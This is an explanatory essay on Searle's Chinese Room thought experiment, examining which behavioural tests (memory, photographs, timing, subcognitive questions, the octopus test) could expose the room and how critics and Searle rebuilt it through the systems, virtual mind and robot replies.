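# The Chinese Room and Behavioural Tests: Versions of the Thought Experiment That No Test Can Expose

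## What does the Chinese Room argue, and what could be tested in it?

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling symbols to send out answers in Chinese that a native speaker might have given. This person runs the program without understanding any Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

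People who understand Chinese can do more than answer questions about a story. For example, they can say what a photograph shows, which the room as Searle first described it might fail to do. Philosophers have since devised versions that pass such tests. Whether this affects Searle's conclusion depends on what he was arguing and what a test of the room would measure.

### The room and the hamburger

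Searle was responding to software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s. It answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories leave out. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, readers answer no, although the story never mentions it. If instead the man is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, they answer yes. Schank's program could get such questions right because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

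Searle then imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he could not reliably tell from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. Someone gives him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He then gets a third batch and more English rules, which he uses to choose the Chinese symbols to hand back. He identifies every symbol purely by its shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script" (the background information about restaurants), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call his replies "answers" and the English rules "the program". In this report, "the operator" means the person who follows the rules, and "the rulebook" means the program he follows.

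The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Searle supposes that the programmers get so good at writing rules, and the operator at following them, that the Chinese answers become "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". To a reader outside, the Chinese and English answers are equally good. But the operator knows that "hamburger" in the English story refers to hamburgers, while all he knows about the Chinese story is that "squoggle squoggle" goes after "squiggle squiggle".

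Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, retold the case for readers of *Scientific American* with baskets of symbols and a single rule book. Someone outside asks, in Chinese, what the operator's favourite colour is, and he hands out symbols that mean he likes blue best but is also fond of green. He has no idea that anyone has asked about colours. The earlier version dealt with questions about restaurant stories, but this one involves something like open conversation, which is far harder to get right.

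The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes similar, earlier ideas. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. He held that a visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day, they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

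### The argument in its short form

Searle argued against a view he named strong AI, which holds that a computer literally understands, and has other mental states, because it runs the right program. His 1980 definition also included the claim that the program explains how people understand. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, much as meteorologists use them to study the weather.

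The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the case against strong AI to three steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 covers *any* system that runs the program, so a single exception is enough, and Searle offers himself as the exception. He doesn't have to show that computers never understand anything. He explicitly defines strong AI as the claim that a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, not that it might be. He accepts that brains are machines that think, and he leaves open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon. A thinking machine that also ran a program would not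 contradict his argument, provided the program alone didn't make it think.

The argument also does not require that anyone has written the program. On one reading, premise 1 means only that such a program could exist, and premise 2 describes what would happen if somebody ran it by hand.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "any system" to "I". If the operator is the thing that runs the program, his ignorance of Chinese is the counterexample Searle needs. But if the operator, the rulebook and the notes run the program together, he is only one component, and many critics have replied that the whole system understands even though he does not. Strong AI's defenders were not always clear about what was supposed to understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank attributed understanding to his group's computer in the title of a 1978 paper, but to the program in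 the body.

### Four ideas behind the dispute

Searle's explanation of why the operator fails rests on a distinction between syntax, which is the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics, which is what the symbols mean. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals" and prints "4" has, in Searle's view, matched one shape to another with no idea that "4" means four. His 1990 article turns this into a derivation. Programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so programs are not sufficient for minds. The third premise is the contested one. Searle writes that it is "at one level" true by definition, but he also presents it as something the room demonstrated. If the premise is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, and critics can ask why they should accept the definition. If the room is the evidence, the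 argument depends heavily on whether we have judged the room correctly.

The Turing test comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Turing started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", and predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. The version Searle addressed is stricter and more ambitious. It holds that if an expert cannot distinguish a computer's performance from that of a human who has some ability, then the computer has the ability too. The Internet Encyclopedia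 of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reads Turing more modestly, as holding that a machine's passing would give us good warrant for attributing thought to it, without a theory of what thought is. That seems a fair reading, though Turing also called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which suggests he did not see the test as evidence about a further fact. The Chinese Room directly challenges the version Searle addressed, but it is a much weaker objection to the modest one, because good evidence can sometimes mislead.

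Behaviourism is the view that to have a mental quality is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. A behaviourist who accepts that the room behaves, and would continue to behave, exactly as a Chinese speaker does must also accept that it understands Chinese. Searle regarded the Turing test as a product of behaviourism, and he meant the room as a counterexample to that view, a system that behaves as a Chinese speaker does without understanding Chinese.

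Functionalists require more than the right behaviour, because they define mental states by their causal roles, including their relations to one another, whatever the states are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparison of a door stop, which can be wood or iron because what makes it a door stop is what it does. A functionalist can agree that two systems might give the same answers while only one of them understood, because the processes inside them might differ. Searle anticipated this point. He wrote that the force of his argument lies in the claim that a person could follow any formal principles you choose without understanding, not in the fact that different machines can produce the same outputs by different principles. The perfect answers are therefore the whole of the case against behaviourism, but against functionalism they mainly serve to block the objection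 that the operator was given a bad program.

### Two senses of "understanding"

Both premises of the short argument use the word "understand", and the two sides have not always meant the same thing by it.

In one sense, understanding is a competence. Someone understands Chinese in this sense if they can follow what others write, draw the obvious inferences, answer sensibly and notice when a question is odd. Schank defined understanding in roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that his program understood in that it could build a linked causal chain of representations of what took place in a story. That chain is an inner structure, but whether the program has one depends on what it can do with a story, regardless of what the process feels like.

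In another sense, understanding is the conscious experience of grasping what a sentence means. A bored reader can get through a page without this experience and then realise that he has taken in nothing.

In 1980 Searle did not commit himself to the second sense. He said that the difference for him between English and Chinese sentences is that he knows what the English ones mean. His stated conclusion was about "intentionality", which he defined as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at, or about, things in the world. A belief about hamburgers, for example, has intentionality. The paper mentions consciousness only in passing.

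Consciousness later became central to Searle's argument. He opens the 1990 article by asking whether a machine could have conscious thoughts in exactly the sense that you and I do. In a 1992 book, quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the mind consists of qualia, meaning subjective conscious experiences, "right down to the ground". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books reported that he held all mental phenomena to be actually or potentially conscious. By 2010 Searle was saying that the Chinese Room had demonstrated that running a program is not by itself sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality".

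The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the original argument does not directly support this shift, and that seems right. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without creating any experience, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language. The operator's report that Chinese means nothing to him is good evidence that he does not consciously understand it, but weaker evidence that there is no competence anywhere in the room, since the room keeps producing correct answers.

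How much we can learn from a test depends on what understanding is. If it is competence, a long and varied examination in Chinese comes close to measuring understanding itself, and it is hard to see what a system that never fails could be missing. But if understanding is a conscious state, the answers are at most indirect evidence of it.

### What a test of the room would be testing

We could test Searle's claim that the operator doesn't understand Chinese by ordinary methods, such as asking him in English what the last batch of symbols was about. He would say that he has no idea. He could be lying, or, as some critics have suggested, he could in principle understand Chinese without knowing it. Still, we settle such questions about people all the time, and nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the operator doesn't understand Chinese.

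A test could instead check whether the room's answers match those of a Chinese speaker. A judge who cannot see the operator sends in questions and compares the replies with a speaker's, as in the Turing test. A behavioural test, meaning any check that uses only what a system does in response to what it is given, can establish whether they match. But Searle stipulates that they do, so the test would reveal nothing new. He arguably leaves the scope of this stipulation vague. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, whereas Searle wanted his conclusion to cover programs that would hold up in the toughest unrestricted conversation. A critic who finds a question that the room would get wrong has therefore found a gap in the description, which Searle can fill by supposing a better rulebook.

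The argument is about whether anything in the room understands Chinese, be it the operator, the whole system or a further mind that the running program creates. The other two results, the operator's ignorance and the flawless answers, don't settle this. Both sides accept these results, which you would expect if Searle is right, but also if the system understands Chinese and the operator is only one part of it.

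"Untestable" can mean that no question put to the room would produce an answer that distinguished it from a native speaker of Chinese. Searle's room is untestable in this sense, by stipulation. But looking inside would reveal the difference, because the room contains an English speaker with a rulebook. Searle thought that such discoveries matter. He granted that if a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it, but he held that we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

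"Untestable" can also mean that no observation would help, even a complete inspection of the room's inner workings. Nothing in the 1980 description makes the room untestable in this stronger sense. The possibility that it is becomes a more serious concern if understanding requires consciousness, because two people could then agree on every answer the room gives and every step the operator takes, and still disagree about whether anyone in the room understands.

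## Which tests would expose the original room?

Searle's stipulation that the room answers like a native speaker covers only written answers to written questions. A judge who slips a photograph under the door or times the replies is testing things that Searle left out of his description. Some of these tests would expose the room itself, but others would show only that the rulebook is badly written or that the operator doesn't know Chinese, which Searle already tells us.

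### The rulebook is not a list of answers

Searle's operator has to consult the story as well as the question. The right answer to "Did the man eat the hamburger?" depends on which hamburger story the operator has been given, so a phrase book that paired each question with a single answer would sometimes be wrong.

The rules can direct the operator to write on scratch paper, return to it later, and repeat a step until some condition holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists scratchpads for intermediate results among the room's contents. In *The Chinese Room* (2000), the cognitive scientist Robert French likewise allows the operator a lookup program of any complexity. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out by hand any step-by-step procedure that a computer can.

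Critics sometimes miss that Searle's operator wasn't using a conversation manual. Georges Rey, a functionalist, protested in 2002 that his theory of thought was not committed to a "conversation manual" model of understanding language. That describes his theory fairly, but it is no objection to Searle.

### Memory, new words and sums

Suppose the judge asks, "What was my first question?" A phrase book has the same reply whatever the first question was, so it will nearly always be wrong. A list whose entries were whole conversations could get it right, but that is a very different machine. A rulebook can also get it right if it has the operator keep notes. He copies each incoming question onto a numbered sheet. When the symbols for "What was my first question?" arrive, a rule sends him back to sheet one, which he can use without knowing what is written on it.

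A newly coined word works in much the same way. The judge might write, "Let's call a spoon with a hole in it a *dalp*. Would you eat soup with a dalp?" A phrase book wouldn't include the word, but a rule can have the operator copy the definition onto a sheet headed with the new word, then replace the word with its definition wherever it appears. The question is then about a spoon with a hole in it, which a good rulebook would have to handle anyway.

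The phrase book can't handle sums with arbitrary numbers because there are too many of them. It would need about eight billion entries just to multiply one five-digit number by another. A rulebook needs only the method that children learn at school, rewritten for Chinese numerals, with scratch paper for the carried digits. If anything, the room would be exposed by answering too quickly and accurately. In Turing's sample dialogue, the respondent takes about thirty seconds over an addition and gets it wrong by a hundred, so a rulebook that imitates a person might need rules for delaying answers and making mistakes.

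A judge who tries all three checks can therefore rule out the phrase book. This matters because many people who find it obvious that the room understands nothing may be imagining a phrase book. But Searle meant his argument to cover programs with working memory and general procedures too, and these checks do not rule out such programs.

### The time, a photograph and a stopwatch

Asking for the current time exposes the room only if the judge has some reason to think that whoever is inside can see a clock. The operator has no rule that mentions a clock, and nothing in his batches of symbols gives the time. But a Chinese speaker without a watch couldn't answer either, and "I don't have a watch" would be a normal reply. *Verbal parity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about asking what is in Tom Cruise's pocket right now. Presumably only Tom Cruise can answer, so it would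 be unreasonable to hold a wrong answer against anyone else.

The room as first described would fail a test that asked it to describe a photograph. If the photograph showed a dog on a sofa, most readers of Chinese could say so. The operator can see the dog too, and could say so in English, but his rules cover only Chinese symbols and the photograph contains none, so he has nothing to write.

French found ways to put much the same test in writing. He imagines a question that asks whether its own last character would embarrass a very shy young woman, with that character drawn in a phallic but perfectly legible way. Any reader of Chinese would get the joke, but the rulebook would need to cover every possible distortion of every character. Another of his questions, which needs no unusual drawing, asks whether an O or an X would be easier to distort to look like a cloud. Nearly everyone would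 say O, but a theory of clouds that covers winds and storms wouldn't help the operator find that answer.

It isn't obvious what failing the picture test would show. A blind person who reads Chinese in Braille would fail it too, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand Chinese. The failure shows that the room's symbols have no connection to sight. Some of Searle's critics think words get their meaning from connections of that kind, so for them the failure matters a great deal. Searle thought adding a camera would make no difference, so he can't treat the missing camera as the reason the room doesn't understand.

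Timing the answers is the most reliable of these checks. Searle's claim was about what anyone could tell by "just looking at my answers", as *Demolishing Searle’s Chinese Room* quotes him, and that doesn't cover how long the answers take. Restrepo, in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, cites an estimate that a brain with 10 billion neurons could perform about 10^16 operations per second. To match that rate, an operator who moved one centimetre per operation would have to travel 10^11 kilometres every second, more than 300,000 times the speed of light. At one operation per second, he would need about 300 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity. A program for Chinese might need far fewer steps than a brain uses, but the judge would still notice the wait.

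The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 1987 essay, "Fast Thinking", that this slowness matters in itself. He wrote that an animal, however complex, isn't practically intelligent if it can't work out what is changing around it in time to fend for itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle's claim was about understanding, not speed of thought. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't decide that we had never understood our own languages.

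Maudlin seems to be right, at least where there is no hurry. Someone who takes a week to answer a letter in Chinese may understand it perfectly well. But Maudlin's answer doesn't address a different lesson that the psychologist Steven Pinker drew from the slowness. If you wave a magnet by hand, you produce electromagnetic waves that oscillate far too slowly to see, and it would be a mistake to infer that light isn't made of electromagnetic waves. In Pinker's view, Searle similarly slowed the computation until we no longer recognised it as understanding. This gives us a reason to distrust our first reaction to the room, though it doesn't show that the reaction is wrong.

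### Questioning the operator

The judge could also bypass the rulebook and talk to the operator directly. In the blog post *Searle's Inside Man*, Zinbiel imagines a room that accepts questions in both languages. The rules handle the Chinese ones, and the operator answers the English ones himself. After an exchange in Chinese about a burger story, he can't say in English what it was about. But if someone asks in Chinese whether he knows what they have been discussing, the rules should produce the answer any speaker would give, that of course he knows they were talking about burgers.

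Personal questions produce a similar mismatch. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that a real conversation would include questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers in Chinese would come from the rulebook and would be true of the operator only by luck. Cole concluded that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than the operator. This leaves open whether anyone does, and a defender of Searle can say that the answers describe nobody, just as a novel can give the height and favourite breakfast of a character who doesn't exist.

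Asking the operator directly to translate the last message into English would expose him at once. If a tester instead puts that request to the room in Chinese, and the rulebook simulates someone who also knows English, the operator will write out an English sentence, which he can read. After enough of these translations, he could start to learn Chinese. To prevent this, Searle needs a rulebook that simulates someone who speaks only Chinese and would reply that she doesn't know any English.

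Suppose someone sends in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire and that whoever is inside should leave by the back door. Following the rules, the operator might hand out an alarmed reply that thanks the sender and promises to leave at once, but he would stay at his desk, whereas a Chinese speaker would run. This is probably the most vivid way to show that the operator hasn't understood the message. It doesn't settle whether the system has, because the rulebook in Searle's original description controls what the operator writes but not where he goes.

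Restrepo, by contrast, thinks the operator would pass any test a psychologist could devise, because he is supposed to behave like a Chinese speaker in every respect. Restrepo argues that the best explanation would be that the operator understands Chinese. If you handed the operator a pencil and asked what it was, he would write the Chinese word for a pencil. Restrepo says the rulebook would contain a command equivalent to "If asked to name a pencil in Chinese", followed by the right symbol.

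Adding a rule that mentions pencils changes the example, because Searle's rules only relate shapes to other shapes. The operator could learn from such a rule what the symbol means, so a rulebook full of them is a bilingual dictionary. Someone who memorised it would know a good deal of Chinese, but Searle never gave it to his operator.

### Kaernbach's experiment

Almost everything in this debate is a prediction about what an imaginary person would do. In 2005, however, Christian Kaernbach published a behavioural test of whether people who master a set of formal rules learn what the symbols mean.

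He used the rules of a finite algebraic field, a limited set of elements that you can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) and always get an element of the same set. A simple example uses the numbers 0 to 4 and throws away multiples of five, so 2 plus 4 makes 1, and 3 times 3 makes 4. If you write A to E in place of 0 to 4, the first sum becomes the rule that C and E give B. Someone who saw only the letters could learn all such rules without realising they were doing arithmetic.

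Kaernbach's participants worked with letters of this kind throughout. They first applied the rules from a table and later from memory. Those who hadn't been told what the letters stood for mastered the rules but didn't report knowing what the letters meant. So far, this is what Searle would expect.

Kaernbach also wanted to test the virtual mind reply, which holds that running a program might create a mind distinct from the operator's. Participants could not report on such a mind, so he compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a control group who knew what the letters meant. The correlation was quite high, but Kaernbach traced it to memory load (how much a participant has to keep in mind) and response priming, in which an earlier response affects the speed of a later one. Both could affect people who treated the letters as mere shapes. He found no trace of tacit knowledge of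 the arithmetic.

The experiment is decent evidence that people can memorise a small set of rules and use them correctly without working out the interpretation. It counts against the idea that an operator who memorised the rulebook would inevitably work out what the symbols mean. But it is much weaker evidence about a full language. A finite field involves no stories or people, and a mathematician would regard the lettered version as the same field under different labels, so there wasn't much meaning for the participants to miss. An operator who remembered years of Chinese conversations would have far more clues to what the symbols mean.

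Kaernbach's experiment is an even weaker test of the virtual mind reply, because defenders of strong AI need not claim that a few memorised tables create a mind. Kaernbach also ruled out hidden understanding by showing that symbol handling explained the reaction times. But according to strong AI, understanding *is* the right kind of symbol handling, so its supporters would expect such an explanation even in a system that understood.

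### How much a conversation can reach

Dennett thought a judge could do without photographs and stopwatches. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), he argued that a short conversation is already a severe test if the judge may talk about anything, because answering draws on a vast stock of knowledge and the machine's designers can't know in advance which part the conversation will require.

In one of Restrepo's examples, Roger leaves his girlfriend for Gail, and the girlfriend wants him back. While Gail is at home ill, he goes to a party, sees several old friends, and comes back late. Gail is distressed and asks him, "Was she there?" We know immediately that "she" is the former girlfriend, although the story has named several other women in the meantime. We work this out from what we know about jealousy and about what someone in Gail's position would worry about, not from grammar. The judge's next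 question could be about boiling an egg, so a program that knew only about restaurants would soon struggle.

This is a good reason to think that a system that keeps passing must contain a lot of organised information. Searle could agree, since he can put as much information into the rulebook as he likes.

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that any machine able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent, but objected that the test is too hard in the wrong way. He compared it to a test for flight devised by islanders who have only seen seagulls fly. They certify something as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters and bats fail.

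French based this on what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". A judge could measure such differences in a sample of people the day before, then give both candidates the same task and see whose timings fit better. The judge could also ask for ratings out of ten, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. Individual answers vary, but not at random. "Flugly" calls up "ugly" but also "snugly" and "cuddly", which French thought made it quite a good name for a bear and a terrible one for a glamorous film star.

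In French's view, only something that had experienced the world as we do could match the average human answers over fifty or a hundred such questions. Even a person with eyes on their knees would give themselves away, because they would have different associations with bicycles, trousers and crowded corridors. In 2000, he applied the same questions to Searle's room and added some about the body, such as whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like pins and needles in your foot or cold water on your head. He reports that people overwhelmingly choose pins and needles. He concluded that the room was impossible and that we should not accept Searle's opening premise.

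Part of French's case for this depends on picturing the rulebook as a phrase book. He objects that made-up words would be "nowhere to be found" in the rules, and that the room would need practically infinite space to cover them all. But by his own account, people judge "Flugly" by the familiar words it resembles. A rulebook could similarly have the operator break a new word into parts and combine scores for each. A finite set of rules would then cover an unlimited number of words.

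French also asks how the right scores could get into the rulebook, which is a harder question. He considers a robot that lives among people and generates the rules from its experience, but objects that building such a robot would amount to building a machine that could pass the Turing test. That may be true, but it would not trouble Searle, because an operator who followed the robot's rules by hand would still have no idea what they were about.

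Restrepo objects that French's reasoning proves too much. If a machine needed our experiences to reproduce our associations, it couldn't even give a credible answer to "How was your morning coffee?", because it has never drunk any. Restrepo says this conclusion must be wrong.

The associations may also already be there in what people write. In 2001, Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could find human-like answers to French's questions by counting how often words occurred together across 350 million web pages. A reply in French's defence, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the program failed on even simple examples because it couldn't account for context or how the words were related. This was a fair criticism of Turney's program, but we can't infer much from it about modern language models, which learn far more from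 text than how often two words appear together.

Even if French is right that his questions would expose the room, an intelligent alien who had learned perfect Chinese would fail them too. French himself says they test specifically for human intelligence. Failing them would confirm what we already know, that the room hasn't lived a human life.

### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a similar case in 2020, but they designed their impostor to fail. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything they write about, but it gets very good at predicting how each will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself. Small talk goes well enough. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks for help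 making a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't suggest anything useful. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" reports a test in which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was given a version of the request put to the octopus, for help fending off a bear with sticks. GPT-2's replies were no help. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This doesn't show that they understand what a bear is, but it does show that the request was testing two things at once. The octopus had never encountered a bear, and it had read only the messages between two people. Language models share only the first disadvantage. They have read so much about bears, sticks and weapons that only a very odd request would be as new to them as this one was to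 the octopus.

By 2024, asking the system whether it understood anything was a more effective test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", and said that it understood English. But when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it said yes and agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension. No ordinary speaker would argue in fluent English that they don't understand English. The encyclopedia notes that developers may be able to fix this, however, and Searle could fix it in the room by changing a few lines of the rulebook.

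## How can the room be rebuilt to pass those tests?

A judge can expose the room Searle first described by asking about anything beyond written Chinese, such as a photograph or a fire in the building. Each failure can be repaired, and most of the repairs date from 1980. Searle's critics proposed several of them because they thought the additions would produce understanding. Searle usually accepted the addition, then put the same operator, who still understood nothing, inside the new machine. This produced a series of test-proof versions, which respond to the tests in question exactly as a competent speaker would.

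### The operator leaves the room

Searle devised the first of these versions to answer the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese even though the operator doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many supporters of this reply. Georges Rey compared the operator to a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out the instructions. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued that people, rather than their brains, understand English, so it is a mistake to look for understanding in the component that does the processing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further, arguing that Searle was contradicting himself because a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it. But that assumes the apparent capacity is real, which the room was meant to put in doubt.

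Searle replied that the operator could memorise the rules and the stores of symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. He still wouldn't understand any Chinese, and neither would the system, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him". This version also passes a check that the original fails. A judge could meet the operator face to face and search his pockets without finding a rulebook. (The computer scientist Hector Levesque later asked whether a rulebook that anyone could memorise would be good enough.)

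Searle's reply assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does either. The philosopher Jack Copeland disputed this with the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations (a fairly advanced kind of mathematics) to get our hands to the right place, but most of us couldn't solve such an equation ourselves. So a part of a person can apparently do something that the person can't. Understanding may differ from solving equations in this respect, but Searle would have to show that it does.

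Searle considered whether the operator contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answered that the two aren't remotely alike, because the English one knows what the story is about while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if having an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because someone could describe digestion as information processing.

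Searle's stomach example is a good objection to the view that all information processing is mental. It is less effective against strong AI, the narrower view that the *right* program produces understanding, because no one has suggested that stomachs run a program for Chinese. His comparison of the two subsystems has a different problem, because he judges what the Chinese subsystem knows by what the operator knows about the Chinese symbols, and his critics deny that these are the same.

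### Passing the salt

Suppose the operator has memorised the rulebook and goes out to dinner. His rules work for speech as well as writing, so he matches sounds to sounds. The woman next to him asks him in Chinese to pass the salt, and then a friend asks him in English what she said. The table below compares him with a guest who speaks both languages.

| At the table | The bilingual guest | The operator | What would close the gap |
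|---|---|---|---|
| The woman asks for the salt | Says "Of course" in Chinese | Says the same | No gap |
| She waits for it | Hands it over | Sits still | Rules that connect the Chinese sounds with what he sees and how he moves |
| She asks in Chinese what she just asked for | Says "The salt" in Chinese | Says the same, from his memorised notes | No gap |
| The friend asks in English what she said | Says "She wanted the salt" | Says "I have no idea" | Rules that also cover English, or an operator who hides his English |

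It is hard to get the operator to pass the salt without teaching him Chinese. A rule in English about picking up the salt would teach him what the sounds meant, as the rule about pencils would have done. The rules could instead tell him which muscles to move, so that he wouldn't know what his arm was about to do. But he would see his hand pass the salt, and after a few more dinners he would probably work out what the sounds meant. The philosopher Tim Crane argued that this would happen to any operator who memorised the rules and then started acting among Chinese people. Searle therefore needs an operator who can't see what his movements achieve.

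If the rules told the operator how to answer the friend's question, he would learn Chinese from his own translations. The rules therefore have to simulate someone who speaks only Chinese, so he should look puzzled and say in Chinese that he doesn't understand. Many Chinese speakers would respond that way, but the operator does understand the question and has to pretend he doesn't.

In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) debated how well the operator could keep this up. The computer scientist Patrick Hayes proposed asking him something in Chinese, then quickly asking in English how it was going while he was still working out the answer. The operator might say "Shut up, I'm trying to keep track of all these damn rules", or he might act like a Chinese speaker who knows no English. Hayes also wondered whether, if someone asked in Chinese what was in the operator's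 left trouser pocket, the answer would be a denial of all knowledge of trousers, or his hand would go down to check without his knowing why.

The philosopher Ned Block replied that an operator who said "Shut up" would still be running the program, but badly. So to pass the test, the operator must never make a mistake. We can stipulate that too, but then he can no longer tell anyone at the table that he understands nothing, and that statement was the best evidence in Searle's favour. Readers of the story still know that he understands nothing, because Searle has told them.

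### A second mind in the same head

If the operator gives one set of answers in English and the program produces another in Chinese, perhaps there are two minds. Cole and Block both compared the memorising operator to someone with multiple personalities. On this view, the operator's failure to understand Chinese proves little, because the other mind understands it.

This is the virtual mind reply, which Kaernbach tried to test. It differs from the systems reply in holding that the new mind is distinct from the whole system as well as from the operator, much as a character in a video game is distinct from the console. Marvin Minsky suggested it in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, and Maudlin later argued that Searle had never adequately answered it. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that the room may contain "two mental systems realized within the same physical space".

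Cole's argument for distinguishing the mind from the system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, uses a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in Chinese reveal one set of memories, beliefs and desires, and the answers in Korean reveal a completely different set. The Chinese speaker says she doesn't know Korean, and the Korean speaker likewise denies knowing Chinese. If there are minds behind these answers, one knows Korean and the other doesn't, so they must be two different minds. Since there is only one operator and one system, Cole concludes that neither mind can be identical with the operator or the system.

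Cole has shown that the operator is the wrong person to ask, but his reasoning starts from "if there are minds behind these answers", and he hasn't shown that there are any. A defender of Searle can therefore say, as with the questions about height and breakfast, that the answers describe nobody.

In the symposium, the computer scientist Donald Perlis thought that was enough. Searle had tried to disprove the claim that the right program creates a mind, so Perlis only needed to find a gap in the argument. The claim was always that a mind would arise at a higher level than the program's steps, and Searle placed himself at the level of the steps. Perlis compared him to someone following rules about pixels and motors that produce brilliant chess. This person might not know he was playing a game, but chess would still be going on.

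The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad denied even that. He argued that chess needs a player, and that here there are only movements we can interpret as chess. He accepted that Searle had no strict proof and that a second mind was logically possible, but replied that no one can prove a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, and we are still right to think it doesn't. Multiple personality usually has causes such as childhood abuse, and Harnad saw no reason to think that memorising a lot of meaningless symbols could have the same effect. He added that if we treated everything we can interpret as a mind as a real one, we might as well stop distinguishing real fires from simulated ones.

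Harnad is right that we need more reason to believe in the second mind than the fact that nobody has ruled it out. But the stone is a poor comparison, because the memorising operator talks sensibly about any subject in a language he doesn't know, and a stone does nothing that an understanding of Chinese would help explain. Whether the fire comparison works depends on what understanding is like. A simulated calculator gives the actual sum, although a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. Harnad thinks understanding is like fire and Perlis thinks it is like addition, and the operator's ignorance of Chinese is compatible with both views.

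### The room inside a robot

The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, proposes a bigger change to the room. It puts the computer in a body with a television camera, arms and legs, so the robot can look around, hammer nails and eat. Supporters of the reply generally think the original room lacked understanding because nothing connected its symbols to the world. Most of us know what hamburgers are because we have seen or eaten them, or because someone has explained them in terms of things we have seen, and a robot could learn the same way.

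Searle put the operator inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know either of these facts. In another version, numbers from the camera arrive on a ticker tape in the corner of his room. If someone shows the robot the photograph of the dog, the camera turns it into symbols, the operator applies his rules, and the robot says in Chinese that there is a dog on the sofa. It can run from a fire, and at dinner it passes the salt. The operator never sees any of this, so he can't learn Chinese by watching what happens. The judge doesn't meet him either, so there is no one at the table to question in English. (To keep up with events, he has to work impossibly fast, which is one more thing to stipulate.)

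The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes telephoning the operator anyway. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might say "I see you!", while the operator, asked in English, complains about the same four walls. If the robot then killed people, no one would charge the operator with murder. Like Cole's argument, this is a good reason to think that any mind the robot has is not the operator's.

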